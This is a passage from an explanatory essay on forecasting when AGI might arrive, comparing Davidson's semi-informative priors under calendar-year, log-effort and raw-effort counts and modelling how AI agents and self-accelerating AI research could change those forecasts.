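| the count starts in 2012 | 393,000 | 2.6 |
| hidden industrial work equals the visible work from 2019 | 755,000 | 13.3 |
| related fields also count | 2.7 million | 4.6 |

Most AI research has a narrow purpose, such as reading X-rays or recommending films, and it is unclear how much of it brings AGI closer. The broadest definitions include people who merely use AI, but a biologist who uses an AI program to sort images of cells is probably not making an attempt at AGI. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, found that papers engaging with AI increased about thirteenfold across 20 fields between 1985 and 2022, or 7% a year. The United Nations University reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025 alone.

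A stricter forecaster might count only research on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Stanford HAI puts about 34,000 of the 258,000 papers from 2024 in this category, or 13%. Applying that share to every year cuts raw effort by 87% but doesn't change the number of doublings. But the share has probably changed. The Dartmouth group aimed at intelligence in general, while most later researchers have had more modest aims. If the relevant share fell from half to a tenth, there would be 2.3 fewer doublings. The share may have risen again recently as companies set out to build AGI, which would add to the doublings of the last few years.

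Industrial research is the largest gap in the recent record. Companies produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 but more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, when universities produced only one. Companies' contributions to the year's 100 most-cited AI papers also fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. If hidden industrial research has equalled the visible kind since 2019, raw effort is 60% higher than the central estimate, but the number of doublings rises by only 0.7. Secret research from before 1956 that doubled what the field inherited would add almost nothing to raw effort but remove one doubling.

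A forecaster could instead count only the leading laboratories, which would make past effort look small and recent growth very fast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their research staff grew from 100 people in 2014 to 10,000 in 2026. These staff would make up about a fifth of the central headcount for 2026 and would have done only about 31,000 researcher-years in total. But the number of staff would have doubled every 1.8 years, compared with every seven years for the central estimate since 2018.

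The downturns of the 1970s and late 1980s, often called AI winters, had little effect on the total amount of research. The table assumes that headcount was half its usual level from 1974 to 1980 and again from 1987 to 1993, then caught up. By the end of 1980, the total would have been 30% lower than without a downturn, or half a doubling. By 2026, the loss is less than 1% of all research because the field was so small during the downturns.

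The start date affects log effort much more than raw effort. The count could start in 1943, when Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch published a mathematical model of nerve cells. Researchers in cybernetics then studied control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines could think. Starting in 1943 adds only about 60 researcher-years but 2.3 doublings, if the central growth rate also applied before 1956. Starting in 2000 removes 4% of raw effort and 63% of the doublings. Starting in 2012, when neural networks became the leading method for recognising images, removes 17% of raw effort and 80% of the doublings. With either later start, the earlier research still counts as part of what the field inherited, but no longer as failed attempts.

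These differences matter less for forecasts than they might seem to. Davidson says that slower past growth would not change his results much, and he recommends using the growth rate expected in the future.

Including related fields changes both counts a great deal. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) treats mathematics, statistics and computer science as the areas where AI techniques originated. Neuroscience, which inspired neural networks, and chip design, which made it possible to train large ones, could also be included. All of these fields were much bigger than AI in 1956. Suppose that 5,000 people in them were doing relevant work that year, and that their number has since grown by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole. Raw effort is then nearly six times the central estimate, but cumulative research has doubled only 4.6 times,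 because so much research had already been done by 1956. It has doubled 0.7 times in the last ten years, instead of 1.7.

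## What each count predicts, and what changes when AI systems do the research

All three counts can use the same formula. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m trials after n failed ones is

m / (β + n + m)

where β is the number of virtual failures. It is also the median number of trials that the forecaster expected at the start.

For calendar years, β is 299 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and 16 trials remained until the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then was 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's central figure for this count. For log effort, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field, because AI research grew faster. The 64 failures become 159, the 16 remaining trials become 40, and the chance rises to 8%.

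His only figure for raw effort, 71%, comes from Laplace's original rule, whose forecasts he does not trust. For a fairer comparison, raw effort should give an ordinary field the same chance of success as the calendar count does. Suppose such a field starts with ten researchers and grows by 4.3% a year. In its first century it completes about 15,400 researcher-years, and the calendar count gives it a 25% chance of success. Raw effort gives the same chance if β is about 46,000 researcher-years.

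The table applies these settings to AI. The figures for the end of 2020 use 11% growth. Those for the end of 2026 use the central estimate of AI research since 1956 and the assumption that the number of researchers keeps growing by 10% a year.

| Count | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | No AGI by the end of 2026, seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% | 81% |
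| Log effort | 8.0% | 4.6% | 59% |
| Raw effort | 72% | 62% | 9% |

The calculation for log effort from the end of 2026 goes as follows:

- At 4.3% growth, 299 years contain 18.2 doublings of cumulative research, so β is 18.2.
- AI research has doubled 12.6 times since the start of 1956 without producing AGI.
- At 10% growth in headcount, it will double about 1.5 more times by the end of 2036.
- The chance of AGI is therefore 1.5/(18.2 + 12.6 + 1.5), or 4.6%.

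The new forecasts are lower than those made in 2021 mainly because they cover ten years instead of sixteen. Over the sixteen years from the end of 2026, the calendar count still gives 4.2% and log effort gives 7.0%. Six more years without AGI make little difference to the forecast of someone who expected it to take centuries.

Uncertainty about the size of the field shifts the forecast by many more percentage points under raw effort than under log effort. With the low and high estimates of AI research, log effort gives a 3.6% and 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while raw effort gives 41% and 80%. Raw effort is also sensitive to the size of the ordinary field used for comparison. If that field starts with 100 researchers instead of ten, the chance falls from 62% to 47%, and if it starts with 1,000, to 14%. Log effort avoids this problem because a small field and a large one can double equally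 fast. To use raw effort with any confidence, a forecaster would need to know how many researcher-years ambitious inventions usually take, which Davidson lists as a question for future research.

The first-trial probability matters a great deal for two of the counts and hardly at all for raw effort:

| First-trial probability per calendar year | Calendar years | Log effort | Raw effort |
|---|---|---|---|
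| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 57% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 4.6% | 62% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.3% | 63% |

If we count attempts by raw effort, the failures so far outnumber the virtual failures in every row, so the forecast depends mostly on how much research the next decade contains relative to all earlier research. At 10% growth, the next decade will contain 1.8 times as much.

### Counting computing power

Davidson also tried a count based on computing power, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This gave his highest central estimate, about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

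To set the chance per trial, he compared computing power with research. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, in seven years. By his estimate, cumulative AI research had doubled about once in that time. He therefore treated five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research. He also assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. These assumptions gave a 7% chance of AGI if the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

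The other estimates behind the 15% compare AI training with computation in biology, such as that of a human brain over thirty years or of animal nervous systems over all of evolution. He calls these comparisons highly speculative. Part of the increase comes from starting the count only when AI systems first used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks, which leaves out most of the failures.

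### Dividing belief between the counts

A forecaster who is unsure which count is right can give each a share of belief. By Bayes' rule, they should then multiply each share by the chance that the count gave to the failures so far, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With equal shares in 1956, this gives:

| Count | Share in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Share at the end of 2026 |
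|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 33% | 81% | 54% |
| Log effort | 33% | 59% | 40% |
| Raw effort | 33% | 9% | 6% |

Averaging the three forecasts with the new shares gives a 6.9% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 23% under the original equal shares. Raw effort's share of belief is only 6%, but it contributes more than half of the 6.9% because its forecast is much higher than the others.

Davidson uses an example to show why the shares have to change. Suppose a button either never makes a sound or makes one on half of all presses, and Alex thinks the two equally likely. If he never revises this belief, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, even after silent ones. That implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button can never make a sound, so his beliefs contradict each other.

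The update in the table tests both the choice of unit and the assumptions that go with it, including the ten researchers in the ordinary field. If that field starts with 100 researchers, raw effort gives a 49% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 and keeps a 26% share of belief, and the average forecast rises to 15%. Failure so far is therefore strong evidence against raw effort only if the forecaster expected AGI to take tens of thousands of researcher-years, rather than hundreds of thousands or more.

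The failure to build AGI so far is also only weak evidence for the calendar count over log effort. A forecaster who started with 50% on each would now have 58% on calendar years and 42% on log effort.

### What the reviewers doubted

Davidson asked several academics to review his work and published their comments with his replies. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines” (2020)* begins with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. Two other reviewers thought that a figure such as 7.3% was far more precise than the judgements behind it.

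A fourth reviewer called the work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions. He had three main objections:

- A single probability can't show how confident the forecaster is. Someone may give a 50% chance of heads to a coin they know to be fair and also to a coin they know nothing about, but these are very different states of knowledge.
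- If AGI requires several breakthroughs in succession, each one should change the inputs for the rest.
- Events that nobody has included in the model, such as a government hostile to AI research, could change the chance of success.

The reviewer preferred to keep separate, weighted forecasts and choose actions that limit how much one could regret the outcome. Davidson replied by accepting that averaging the forecasts suits only people who want the best result on average. He illustrated the difference with a choice about investing in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Suppose four of five equally plausible forecasts say that AGI is far and one says it is near. Not investing is then better on average, by 1 to 0.6. But not investing could turn out worse than the alternative by 2, and investing by only 1, so a person who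 wants to limit regret should invest.

This objection matters more for the three counts than for Davidson's original figures. A forecaster who averages 2.6%, 4.6% and 62% gets a number that none of the counts supports. Someone making plans may learn more from the separate forecasts than from their average.

### Evidence that the priors leave out

None of the percentages above uses evidence about what AI systems can do, although a great deal was available by 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the longest tasks that an AI system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do them. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that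 this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. A forecaster who knows this should put much less weight on a prior that would be the same if AI had made no progress.

The priors are still useful, more narrowly, for showing how little the decades of failure should reduce someone's confidence in AGI. A forecaster who gives AGI a very low chance by 2036 needs a reason other than past failure, such as evidence that AI systems lack an ability that will be hard to develop.

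### A workforce that can multiply in months

A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, so the number of researchers rarely grows by more than a few tens of percent a year. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are software, so a company with enough computers can start thousands of copies at once. Research effort in AI could therefore surge, and a surge is where the predictions of the three counts differ most.

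Suppose that at the start of 2027, AI agents expand the research workforce to 100 times its human size, and that each agent does as much research as a person. That year would count as one year by the calendar, 100 normal years by raw effort, and about 24 by log effort. The last figure comes from cumulative research doubling 3.6 times in the year instead of 0.15 times.

The next table extends this to ten years. The number of human researchers again grows by 10% a year, and the total workforce stays at the given multiple of that number. The fourth column allows for researchers getting in each other's way, with λ = 0.4 in both AI and the ordinary field.

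| Workforce from 2027 to 2036 | Calendar years | Log effort | Log effort with crowding | Raw effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human researchers only | 2.6% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 62% |
| 10 times as many | 2.6% | 12% | 9.3% | 94% |
| 100 times as many | 2.6% | 20% | 15% | 99% |

The forecasts based on calendar years and log effort differ by less than a factor of two with only human researchers, but by more than a factor of seven with a workforce a hundred times as large.

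Serial constraints are the only reason to keep counting calendar years through such an expansion, and AI may weaken those too. An AI agent that reads and writes faster than people do can finish a chain of reasoning sooner. It cannot shorten a training run that takes three months on the available computers, though it might find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller run.

### Agent-years and researcher-years

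Counting an agent as a researcher assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that the standard research model makes this assumption. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Copying an agent also differs from hiring people, who vary in ability and ideas. The copies are all equally able and may all choose the same approach to a problem.

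Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. People still have to do the remaining tasks, and a shortage of work on one task limits the value of work on the others. If L is the number of human researchers and h is the share of tasks that only humans can do, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise total research above

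L × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If people are needed for half of the tasks, the limit is 0.5^(−2.56), or 5.9 times what the humans would produce alone. The table shows total research as a multiple of what the humans would produce alone. It measures AI labour as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work on the tasks that AI can do.

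| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human workforce | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 370 |

How much research another agent adds depends on what agents can do and how many are already at work, so agent-years can't be converted to researcher-years at a fixed rate. When AI can do half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times the human workforce adds 900 agent-years per human researcher, but only as much research as a third of a researcher-year. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the first ten agents per human are worth almost exactly one researcher each.

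A forecaster can still count by effort, but should count the total research that people and agents produce rather than the number of agents. If AI could do half of the research tasks throughout the decade to 2036, and there were no crowding, even unlimited agents would raise the log-effort forecast only from 4.6% to about 10%.

The information needed for such a count is scarce. AI companies report that AI has sped up their research, but Tadepalli notes that they publish different statistics and that there is no agreed measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be more useful than the number of agents or the amount of code they write.

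### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Agents may also help to develop better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human researchers or computing power. In their basic model, the condition is

φ + f > 1

As before, φ describes how existing technology affects further research. The new term, f, is the percentage by which research speeds up when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The speedup occurs because better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers. If φ is 0.8, progress accelerates whenever f is above 0.2. If φ is −1, f has to be above 2.

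Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress speeds up. Someone who counts only human researchers would see each researcher-year bring a larger percentage improvement than the last, as if φ were above 1, so even counting human researcher-years equally would give too few trials to the later years. If they also counted the agents' research, they would see that total effort had grown and could keep using log effort.

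Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI systems, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported productivity gains among AI engineers, they estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold, although they find that the effect has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the reported gains may be unreliable.

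Tadepalli instead asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. For that to happen, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the AI labour available from a fixed stock of computers and the limit set by the tasks that only humans can do. If AI systems became more efficient but no more capable, a huge number of agents would be held up by those human tasks. Greater capability without greater efficiency would spread the same computers over more tasks.

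| Condition | Best estimate (must be above 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

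The two papers are compatible, because a feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and become strong enough once AI can do more of the research. But Tadepalli's 49% leaves out some obstacles. The model covers only the computing power that runs the agents, not the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu found that a shortage of computers for experiments could make extra researchers almost useless. Some of the model's inputs also come from only a few years of data.

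Neither paper forecasts AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at improving their own scores on research tests while making much slower progress at other work. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then be less likely to produce AGI than it was in the past. This would break the assumption that links log effort to the growth model, so even a forecaster who had measured the AI systems' research correctly would overestimate the chance of AGI.
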